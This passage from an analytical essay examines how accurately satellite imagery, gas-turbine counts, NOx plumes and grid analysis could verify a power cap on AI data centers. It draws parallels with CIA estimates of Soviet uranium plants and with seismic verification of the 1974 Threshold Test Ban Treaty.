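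### Which gas turbines are running

A site that generates some of its own power can use more than its substation delivers. Colossus 1 gets about 300 MW from the grid and additional power from about a dozen gas turbines, according to WPLN's *This data center rivals TVA's largest coal plant for climate pollution*. Epoch AI puts the site's IT power alone at 340 MW, so an estimate based on the substations would be too low.

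Turbines are fairly easy to count from above, but their capacity varies a lot. A letter from US congressman Frank Pallone (2026) gives 105 MW for 16 turbines at Colossus 1 in June 2024, or about 6.6 MW each. Earthjustice's *60-Day Notice of Intent to Sue* gives 495 MW for 27 turbines, or about 18 MW each, at the plant in Southaven, Mississippi, that powers Colossus 2. Applying the Colossus 1 average to the Southaven plant would underestimate its capacity by almost two-thirds.

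Thermal images show clearly which turbines are on because turbine exhaust is hundreds of degrees hotter than the air. In April 2025, the Southern Environmental Law Center, a nonprofit law firm, commissioned a flight over Colossus 1. Local officials had said that only 15 turbines were operating, according to the Southern Environmental Law Center (2025), but DeSmog's *xAI Data Center Emits Plumes of Pollution, New Video Shows* reports that 33 of the 35 turbines were giving off heat. This result is clearer than SatVu's thermal image of the bitcoin mine in Rockdale because it provides a count of running turbines that contradicts a specific claim.

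Floodlight's *'A different set of rules'* reports that a drone survey of the Southaven plant in late January 2026 found 15 of 27 turbines running. If those 15 were of average size for the site, they could have supplied up to about 275 MW, but the images don't show whether each was at full power. Public records showed that 18 turbines had run at some time since November, so a single survey can miss turbines that run only occasionally.

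### Nitrogen dioxide and carbon dioxide

Gas turbines also emit nitrogen oxides (NOx), including nitrogen dioxide, which satellites can detect. NASA's TEMPO instrument measures nitrogen dioxide over North America every hour during daylight, in pixels of about 2 by 4.5 km. *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space* (Gauld, Varon and colleagues, 2026) used TEMPO data to estimate NOx emissions from the Southaven plant.

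The team rotated each image so that the wind always blew in the same direction, then averaged two weeks of images to make the plume clearer. They subtracted the pollution that was there before the turbines arrived. They then multiplied the amount of nitrogen dioxide across the plume by the wind speed to get the rate at which the gas left the site, and used a further factor to convert this to all nitrogen oxides. When the team tried the method at seven power plants with monitors in their chimneys, the estimates were too low by a factor of 1.78, so they multiplied their Southaven figures by 1.78.

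Gauld and colleagues first detected emissions in December 2025 and found an average of 870 ± 165 kg of NOx per hour after February 2026. Emissions rose more slowly than installed capacity, which suggests many turbines were not yet running fully.

In *Temporary gas turbines powering a US AI data center*, Qiang, Huang and colleagues (2026) found a similar increase using a second satellite instrument. Nitrogen dioxide near the turbines rose by about half in April to July 2026, compared with the previous two years. Relative to each location's usual variation, this was the largest increase at any of 656 American urban locations since 2020. The increase extended downwind and grew with the number of turbines, so the plant was almost certainly the source.

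But the emissions are a poor guide to megawatts. Qiang and colleagues calculated about 216 kg of NOx per hour for April to July from the turbine models, their typical emission rates and how often they ran. Gas deliveries later in the summer implied 181 to 309 kg per hour. Gauld and colleagues' satellite average is about four times the 216 kg figure, although the periods differ slightly. The turbines may emit more than is typical for their models, the satellite estimate may be too high, or both.

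Qiang and colleagues' figures imply that the fleet generated about 590 MW on average and emitted 0.37 kg of NOx per megawatt-hour. At that emission rate, the satellite estimate of 870 kg per hour would correspond to about 2,400 MW, more than the 1,771 MW of turbines installed by late July.

Pollution controls make the conversion even less reliable. Some of the turbines use selective catalytic reduction, which removes most of the nitrogen oxides (NOx) from the exhaust. These units produced about 22% of the fleet's electricity but only 2% of its NOx. If the operator shifted generation to them, emissions would fall while power stayed the same. Stack tests at a data center campus in Abilene found about 0.02 kg of NOx per megawatt-hour from turbines with these controls. At that rate, 5,000 MW of turbines would emit 100 kg per hour, roughly the smallest amount Qiang and colleagues' method could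 have detected at Southaven in spring.

Carbon dioxide would be a better measure because these controls don't remove it, and the amount a turbine emits depends directly on how much gas it burns. But the 7 to 8 million tons a year that WPLN reports for the Southaven turbines is a calculation that assumes they run full time. If they ran at about 40% of capacity, as Qiang and colleagues' figures suggest, the total would be closer to 3 million. A satellite would also have to distinguish the plume from the large amount of carbon dioxide already in the air.

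Gas deliveries may be the most useful evidence. Dividing the fuel's energy by the energy a turbine needs per megawatt-hour gives the plant's output, regardless of its pollution controls. American pipeline companies publish scheduled deliveries, but an observer of a foreign site might not have such records. None of these methods would measure power that a site takes from the grid.

### The electricity supply of Soviet uranium plants

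In the 1950s, the CIA wanted to know how much electricity Soviet nuclear plants used because their output of uranium and plutonium depended on it. *The Decryption of a Picture*, a 1967 article by Lowenhaupt in the agency's journal, describes how the analyst Charles Reeves worked out the electricity use of plants in the Urals.

In August 1958, Reeves found a photograph in *Ogonëk*, a Soviet magazine, of the control room for the region's power grid. A large board on the wall showed power stations, substations and the lines between them. Censors had covered the names and meters and cropped the picture, but Reeves had worked in a similar control room in Boston.

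Reeves first recognized a hydroelectric station because the pattern of its lines matched a diagram in a Soviet trade journal. Reeves then used published descriptions of those lines to identify the substation serving Sverdlovsk and other stations. Some of these could be checked by counting the generator symbols on the board, which showed the correct numbers, five and eight, for two stations that a British delegation had visited.

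Filling in the rest took months and drew on 103 references in Soviet newspapers and technical journals, as well as reports from returned prisoners of war. Photographs from high-altitude balloons showed the paths builders had cut through forests for power lines. One Soviet book described a new 102-mile line from Nizhnyaya Tura to Sverdlovsk. Reeves measured 102 miles along the railroad and found that the distance ended at Verkh Neyvinsk, the site of a gaseous diffusion plant for enriching uranium, not at Sverdlovsk.

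Reeves concluded that seven 110-kilovolt lines and three 220-kilovolt lines supplied the Verkh Neyvinsk complex. The number of lines was not enough to determine how much power the complex used, because the ten lines would carry about 990 MW at 400 amperes each but about 1,490 MW at 600 amperes. Reeves also used the output of the power stations connected to the lines and calculated how the power would divide among the lines.

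In April 1959, Reeves estimated that the uranium plant at Verkh Neyvinsk received 1,000 MW, give or take 15%. The estimate for the plutonium reactor at Kyshtym was 150 MW, give or take 30%. That July, an American U-2 spy plane photographed Verkh Neyvinsk, and a detailed study of the pictures suggested the estimate for the plant was about 10% too high. Clouds covered Kyshtym, so photographs from the flight could not be used to check the reactor estimate.

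This was an impressive result from a censored photograph, but the 10% is a difference between two estimates, because the U-2 pictures showed the equipment more clearly but did not measure electricity use. The pictures also confirmed that symbols Reeves might have mistaken for transformers were switches, which supported the decision to rely on lines and power stations instead of substations.

CIA economists also tried estimating all the electricity generated in a region and subtracting what ordinary users consumed. A small error in the regional total can cause a large error in the remainder. A later study, CIA's *Electric Power in the Ural Region, USSR*, used aerial and satellite photographs to estimate about 6,500 MW of capacity in the area. A 5% error in that total would be 325 MW, about a third of the estimate for Verkh Neyvinsk.

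Reeves' approach would be easier today, since satellites can photograph most overhead lines and many grid operators publish maps. It would work better for a data center with its own power station than for one on a busy city grid, where the same lines serve many customers and some cables run underground. Diffusion plants ran steadily for months, so the electricity supplied at one time was a good guide to the yearly total, but an AI site could be half empty and use much less electricity than its lines and power stations can supply.

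## How accurately a power cap could be verified

Suppose an agreement limited every AI site to 500 MW of IT power capacity, and an observer had to check one site from satellite images alone. An estimate of 510 MW would be weak evidence of a violation, since a site exactly at the cap could easily produce that estimate. The observer has to choose an alarm level, an estimate high enough to justify an accusation or a demand for an explanation. Raising this level would reduce false accusations against complying countries but increase the number of missed violations.

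### Where to set the alarm

Epoch AI expects its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time. Assume that the errors are log-normal, which means that they follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. An estimate is then as likely to be 1.4 times too high as 1.4 times too low. On any bell curve, 80% of the values lie within 1.28 standard deviations of the middle, so the standard deviation of the logarithm is:

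ln(1.4) ÷ 1.28 = 0.263

This is a typical error of about 26%. If the observer wants a site exactly at the cap to set off a false alarm only 5% of the time, the alarm level must be 1.645 standard deviations above the cap:

alarm level = 500 MW × e^(1.645 × 0.263) ≈ 770 MW

A site with a true capacity of 770 MW would exceed the alarm level only half the time, because its estimate is as likely to be low as high. For the observer to catch it 90% of the time, the site must be 1.4 times larger still:

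770 MW × 1.4 ≈ 1,080 MW

The observer would catch 17% of 600 MW sites, 46% of 750 MW sites and 84% of 1,000 MW sites, so a country could build a site of twice the legal size and still have some chance of escaping notice.

With a typical error of 10%, the alarm level falls to about 590 MW, and the observer has a 90% chance of detecting a 670 MW site. This is much more useful, but nobody has shown that an observer can achieve a 10% error for a foreign data center. The errors of 6 to 12% at instrumented cooling towers applied only to averages over many plumes.

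The observer can also accept more false alarms to catch smaller violations. All figures in the table are for a 500 MW cap.

| False alarms for a site at the cap | Alarm level, factor-of-1.4 error | Size caught 90% of the time | Alarm level, 10% error | Size caught 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 920 MW | 1,290 MW | 630 MW | 720 MW |
| 5% | 770 MW | 1,080 MW | 590 MW | 670 MW |
| 20% | 620 MW | 870 MW | 540 MW | 620 MW |

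A 20% false-alarm rate would be intolerable if every alarm led to sanctions, but it might be acceptable if an alarm led only to a visit. Bernstein thought thermal images of enrichment plants could be useful in this way. A country could avoid most false alarms by staying well below the cap. At a 5% alarm level of 770 MW, a 400 MW site would set off the alarm less than 1% of the time.

By the same arithmetic, a site at the cap would produce an estimate below about 325 MW only 5% of the time, so an estimate below that level is good evidence of compliance. An estimate between 325 and 770 MW would be weak evidence either way. Epoch AI's figures for the first Fairwater building (369 MW) and Colossus 1 (340 MW) are both in this range, so an observer with only images could not confidently conclude that either site was under the cap.

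The chance of a false alarm grows with the number of sites. If a country had 20 sites exactly at the cap, with independent errors, there would be a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. Keeping that chance to 5% for the whole country would require raising the alarm level to about 1,040 MW. A site would then have to draw about 1,460 MW for the observer to have a 90% chance of detecting it.

These margins are large even for a fast-growing industry. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record IT power capacity of a single site has doubled every ten months. At that pace, a site would take about four months to grow from 500 to 670 MW and about 11 months to reach 1,080 MW.

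The 1.4 factor also does not account for the risk of misidentifying the equipment, as happened at Fairwater. Even a perfect estimate of a site's megawatts would not establish its computing power, because chips differ in efficiency.

### Why more images don't always help

Averaging images reduces random error, which changes from one image to the next, but not error that every image shares, such as a wrong assumption about a chiller's capacity. Suppose the 26% error consists of a 17% random error and a 20% shared error. (The two combine as the square root of the sum of their squares.) Averaging 100 images cuts the random part to 1.7% but leaves the total at about 20%. The alarm level drops from 770 to about 700 MW, and the size that the observer catches 90% of the time drops from 1,080 to about 900 MW. Another 10,000 images would hardly change either figure. For estimates based on counting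 equipment, this split probably overstates the benefit of averaging, because a second photograph mostly shows the same machines.

Adding up many sites works in a similar way. A country with a national cap of 10,000 MW might have 20 sites of 500 MW each. If the errors at each site are independent, some estimates will be too high and others too low, so much of the error will cancel in the total. A mistake the analyst makes at every site won't cancel at all. The table keeps the error at each site at 26% and changes only how much of it the sites share.

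| Error that all sites share | Error in the national total | Alarm level, 5% false alarms | Total caught 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6% | 11,000 MW | 11,900 MW |
| 15% | 16% | 13,000 MW | 15,900 MW |
| All 26% | 26% | 15,400 MW | 21,600 MW |

(An estimate that is 1.4 times too high misses by more megawatts than one that is 1.4 times too low, so a sum of such estimates runs about 3.5% high. The table assumes that the analyst has corrected for this.)

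If the errors in site estimates are independent, a national cap is much easier to check than a cap on each site. Even a moderate shared error removes most of that advantage. With a 15% shared error, measuring 100 sites instead of 20 would barely help, because adding sites doesn't reduce the shared error.

In Climate TRACE's estimates for American power plants, large errors at individual plants mostly canceled in the total, roughly as independent errors would. But its estimates of generation at 50 Indian plants were too low by nearly 8,000 MW in total.

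Estimates for a foreign country's data centers could easily share an error of this kind. One company might build most of the country's sites to a standard design, or run its coolant hotter than analysts assume. The host could learn whether published estimates were too high or too low by comparing them with its own meter readings, but the foreign observer could not.

### The 150-kiloton precedent

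Governments faced almost the same problem in verifying the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in July 1974. It limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, the explosive energy of 150,000 tons of TNT. Analysts estimated the size of a test from its seismic waves. *Seismic methods for verifying test ban treaties*, a conference paper, divides the work into detecting an event, identifying it as an explosion and estimating its yield. At the 150-kiloton limit, detection and identification were easy, but estimating yield was remarkably contentious. Similarly, finding a large data center is much easier than measuring its electricity use.

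The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), written for the US Congress, examines the dispute in detail. American officials often described their seismic estimates of yield as accurate to a factor of two. By convention, this meant the true yield would be between half and twice the estimate 95% of the time. Most seismologists thought newer methods could achieve a factor of 1.5.

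Epoch AI's uncertainty factor of 1.4 covers only 80% of cases. Under the stricter convention seismologists use, the factor is about 1.67. Counting cooling equipment is therefore somewhat more accurate than the official seismic figure, but less accurate than the newer seismic methods. The table applies the same 5% false-alarm rate to each method.

| Method | Error factor, 95% of cases | Alarm level, as a multiple of the limit | Violation caught 90% of the time |
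|---|---|---|---|
| Seismic, official figure | 2.0 | 1.8 | 2.8 |
| Epoch AI's IT power estimates | 1.67 | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| Seismic, newer methods | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| Seismic, calibrated test site | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| Power estimate with a 10% error | 1.22 | 1.2 | 1.3 |

Much of the error in seismic estimates of Soviet nuclear yields was the same from test to test. American scientists had based their formula for estimating yield mainly on tests in Nevada, where hot rock deep underground absorbs much of the seismic waves' energy. The main Soviet test site, in eastern Kazakhstan, sits on older, colder rock that transmits the waves strongly. The formula therefore made Soviet tests look much larger than they were, and measuring more of them would have repeated the mistake. A model based on one country's cooling equipment could similarly misestimate data-center electricity use in another country.

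The Reagan administration concluded that several Soviet tests had likely violated the 150-kiloton limit. About 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests since 1974 had estimated yields above the limit, depending on the method. But when analysts applied the same methods to American tests, about the same number appeared to exceed it. The Office of Technology Assessment also cites statistical studies that found the Soviet results consistent with compliance.

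A government could test satellite estimates on its own data centers before accusing anyone of breaking a power cap. It could estimate their power use from satellite images, compare the estimates with meter readings, and count how many sites within the cap appeared to exceed it.

Skeptics argued that the treaty was effectively unverifiable. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* describes their worry that a factor-of-two error could occasionally make a 150-kiloton test look like one of 300 kilotons. They worried more that a 300-kiloton test could look like one of 150 kilotons. The Office of Technology Assessment replied that a 300-kiloton test had less than a 1 in 40 chance of looking like 150 kilotons or less. The chance that two such tests would both look that small was about 1 in 1,600, and for three tests it was about 1 in 64,000.

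Those odds make cheating look harder than it was because, as the Office of Technology Assessment acknowledges, a test would escape an accusation unless it looked clearly illegal. With a 5% false-alarm rate, the alarm level would have been about 268 kilotons, and a single 300-kiloton test would have escaped it about 38% of the time. Three such tests would all have escaped only about 5% of the time, so the argument is much stronger for repeated cheating than for a single test.

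The protection that repeated measurements give also depends on the errors being random. A random error is as likely to exaggerate a violation as to hide it, and a cheater can't predict which. But if estimates are consistently too low, a country that knows this can exploit it. Each nuclear test gave seismologists a new measurement with a partly new error, whereas another photograph of the same chillers mostly repeats the earlier error. Repeated measurements would therefore protect a power cap less than they protected the nuclear test limit.

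### Calibration with the host's help

The Office of Technology Assessment thought the most useful way to reduce the error was to calibrate the test sites, either by setting off explosions of known yield or by measuring a few explosions with another method and comparing the results with the seismic estimates. One such method, CORRTEX, used an electrical cable in a hole beside the nuclear device. The shock wave crushed the cable from the bottom up, and the speed of the crushing gave the yield. On-site measurements like these had an error factor of about 1.3, and calibrated seismic estimates could match that from a distance.

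In July 1987, the Soviet Union invited American scientists to its test site to measure explosions with both methods, in exchange for similar access in Nevada. Teams visited each other's sites in January 1988 to prepare. According to the Senate Intelligence Committee, Presidents Bush and Gorbachev signed new verification protocols on June 1, 1990, almost 16 years after their predecessors signed the treaty.

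The equivalent for a power cap would be temporary meters at several of a country's data centers, to show whether satellite estimates ran high or low there. The correction would not last as long, because a data center can double in size or replace its cooling equipment within a year, while the rock under a test site stays the same for centuries.

The treaty's history also shows that the standard of proof can shift. In 1974, negotiators accepted a factor-of-two error, or about 2.5 under the later 95% convention. By the late 1980s, the acceptable factor had become 1.3, and many people thought this was simply because CORRTEX could achieve it. The Office of Technology Assessment objected that governments should first decide how much protection they need against cheating, then judge the methods against that need.

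To set a power cap, the parties would have to decide how large an undetected site would be dangerous. If they want a 90% chance of catching a 1,000 MW site, with a 5% false-alarm rate, they would have to set the cap at about 460 MW using estimates like Epoch AI's. If the estimates had a 10% error, they could set it at about 750 MW. Better measurement would therefore let countries build larger sites legally without weakening the agreement.

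Some small breaches of a power cap will happen by accident. When the United States and the Soviet Union limited the size of nuclear tests, they recognized that a device might explode with slightly more force than its designers expected. They agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would lead to consultations but not count as violations. A power cap could include a similar allowance for breaches caused by a hot afternoon or a failed control system.

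### Capacity, draw or yearly energy

The 1.4 factor applies to estimates of capacity, so the calculations for a 500 MW cap hold only if the agreement limits how much power a site could use. If it limits how much the site actually uses, an observer learns much less from counting equipment.

A site with 700 MW of IT capacity might be capped at drawing 500 MW of IT power. It would comply at 70% of capacity, drawing 490 MW, but would exceed the cap by 40% at full power. An alarm based on counting cooling equipment would go off equally often in both cases, because the equipment is the same.

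An observer would need a method whose estimates change with the site's power draw, and no one has measured the error of such a method at a data center. The best monthly estimates for power plants with large cooling towers had a typical error of 15% of capacity. If a model for data centers were as accurate, the error for the 700 MW site would be about 105 MW, and the alarm level would be about 670 MW. Even if the site ran at full power all month, the observer would have only about a 60% chance of detecting the breach.

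A limit on yearly energy would make short peaks and cloudy weeks less important. A site averaging 500 MW uses 4.38 million megawatt-hours in a year, and a few days at 700 MW hardly change that. Random errors from the weather would also average out more over a year. But errors shared across the measurements would remain, which is probably why Climate TRACE's yearly estimates were little better than its monthly ones.

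The result would also come late. A site drawing 1,000 MW would use its yearly allowance by early July, and might finish the computing the agreement was meant to prevent before anyone had a full year of images. An agreement could reduce this delay by limiting energy over each month or quarter, though the observer would then have fewer images to average.

A cap on capacity is the only one of the three that current satellite methods can check even roughly. Its main drawback is that spare cooling and empty halls would count against the limit, which operators would probably object to.

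### Sites that nobody has declared

A national cap also depends on finding every site that matters. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) argue in *How to Catch a GPU* that satellites can reliably detect data centers above about 10 MW, enough to power roughly 10,000 Nvidia H100 processors, but that detection becomes much less reliable below that size.

Koopmanschap and Barten's main evidence is an image classifier that Joshua Clymer built in 2025. It found every data center above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four of the smaller ones (0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW). They note that this is a single analysis, so smaller sites may be detectable with more effort or better intelligence.

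The perfect score above 10 MW also doesn't prove that the classifier would find every large site. Even if the sample had included 30 large sites, finding all of them would be consistent with a true miss rate of nearly 10%. Such a sample also includes only sites that somebody already knew about, and undeclared sites might look different. The score also doesn't measure how many ordinary buildings the classifier would flag by mistake. Even a 1% false-alarm rate would produce about 1,000 false leads in a search of 100,000 large buildings.

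Koopmanschap and Barten attribute the weakening to the cooling equipment. A 10 MW data center can fit into about 2,000 square meters, and a row of large cooling towers beside such a small building is unusual. Only 3% of American commercial buildings smaller than about 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones. A 1 MW data center is more likely to use air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and hotels. A 0.1 MW data center can fit in a 12-meter container with ordinary air-conditioning units.

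This reasoning may be too optimistic for newer AI sites, many of which use dry coolers or air-cooled chillers whatever their size. If each chiller could support 1.65 MW, as at Colossus 2, a 10 MW site would need only six or seven chillers, about as many as a large hospital might have.

Electricity records could help if a utility shared them. A data center tends to draw power steadily day and night, unlike most offices and shops. But smelters, chip factories and bitcoin mines do too, so investigators who found a steady 10 MW load would know where to look but not what was inside. Smaller loads are even harder to pick out. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate by Pilz and Heim that the world has 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 MW, but 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW.

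Undetected small sites would matter less to a power cap than these numbers suggest. A hundred sites of 5 MW would add 500 MW to a national total, or 5% of a 10,000 MW cap, which is slightly less than the error in measuring 20 known sites under the most favorable assumption. A thousand such sites would be a serious problem because they would use half the cap, but filling them would take a great many chips, and buying those chips might leave other evidence.

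No public inventory comes close to covering every site. Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity on December 3, 2026, with a 90% interval of 30 to 79%. The estimate was 44% in September, when the database had 86 sites instead of 96.

The 54% is missing mostly because Epoch AI concentrates on the largest sites and on those that opened in 2024 or later, and because most of its entries are in the United States, not because the sites are hidden. A government with its own satellites and analysts could presumably find many more. Still, an estimate of the total can be uncertain. If power were spread across sites in the same way as computing, the database's 19.6 gigawatts would imply a world total of about 43 gigawatts, but anything from 25 to 65 would fit the interval. That range excludes any error in measuring the sites themselves.

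Counting chips can narrow the uncertainty. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI data that link 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. They think investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving around a million unaccounted for, which they treat as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. If each chip were equivalent to an H100, a million would need about 1,000 MW, as much as two sites at the 500 MW cap.

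Deliberate concealment would weaken all of these methods, and Koopmanschap and Barten think hidden sites of roughly 10 to 100 MW could not be ruled out.

### Satellites beside meters and inspectors

Researchers who have designed verification systems for AI agreements generally give satellites a supporting role, but they disagree about how much satellites can do. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists ten methods, five of which a government can use without the other side's permission. Those five include remote sensing and energy monitoring. The other five depend on inspections or on special features in the chips.

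Wasil and colleagues call infrared imaging particularly promising because computing hardware gives off heat that is difficult to mask. That heat is reasonable evidence that a large site is running, but much weaker evidence of how much power it uses, since fans can keep the exhaust at nearly the same temperature while the load changes. Wasil and colleagues are more cautious about energy monitoring and expect that coarse measurements may catch only large violations, which agrees with the calculations for a 500 MW cap.

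No single method is likely to be foolproof, but several together could cover each other's weaknesses if they fail independently. If three independent estimates were each within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time, combining them would give an estimate within a factor of about 1.21 equally often, by the arithmetic that the Office of Technology Assessment used for seismic methods. The smallest site that an observer could catch 90% of the time would then fall from 1,080 MW to 780 MW. The improvement would be much smaller if all three estimates relied on the same permit or the same guess about coolant temperature.

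Scher and Thiergart rate both visual and infrared satellite monitoring as highly feasible and think governments could set it up in less than a year, though they call most of their ratings quick, low-confidence estimates. They doubt that satellites could tell AI data centers from other kinds, and think that even telling data centers from other industrial buildings could be hard. They suggest that a working data center might stand out in infrared by staying within a narrow temperature range all day. An observer could start to test this by comparing HotSat-2's noon and midnight images of the same site.

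Scher and Thiergart propose power accounting inside a site, in which inspectors would calculate how much electricity the declared chips should use and compare it with the site's actual draw. A large gap could point to undeclared chips. The comparison becomes difficult when a site mixes old and new chips, or AI chips and ordinary servers, because each uses a different amount of power.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, rely least on satellites. They describe six largely independent layers of verification:

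- security features built into the chips
- devices that intercept data passing between chips
- sensors, such as power meters, attached to the computing equipment
- whistleblower programs
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence work

Baker and colleagues put satellite and aerial images outside the six, in a group of 15 supplementary methods that are either too limited in scope to verify a goal alone or too easy to get around. They see images as most useful for choosing suspect sites to inspect.

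These systems are demanding because they are meant to check what the chips compute. Baker and colleagues estimate that verifying such claims precisely might take a sensor or data-intercepting device for every AI chip, which would mean making and installing millions of them. One per server rack would be cheaper but less precise. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) says it may be possible to verify rules on data-center AI within a few years if governments make a serious effort. One scheme it describes would need new verification hardware in data centers and a separate, mutually verified data center for private computations.

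Verifying a power cap requires a trustworthy meter on each grid connection and on-site generator, but no information about what the computers are doing. The meters utilities use to bill large customers are typically accurate to within about 1%. With a 1% error and a 5% false-alarm rate, the alarm threshold for a 500 MW cap would be about 508 MW, and the observer would have a 90% chance of detecting a site that draws 515 MW.

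The main weakness would then be unmetered electricity. Satellites are well suited to looking for it because a new substation, power line or row of gas turbines is visible in ordinary photographs. Inspectors could then ask to see what the new equipment supplies. They could also use images to check whether a meter reading is plausible. If a site reported 300 MW of facility power, but thermal images showed heat from turbines that could supply 600 MW and cooling equipment running in every hall, the other side would have good reason to request a visit.
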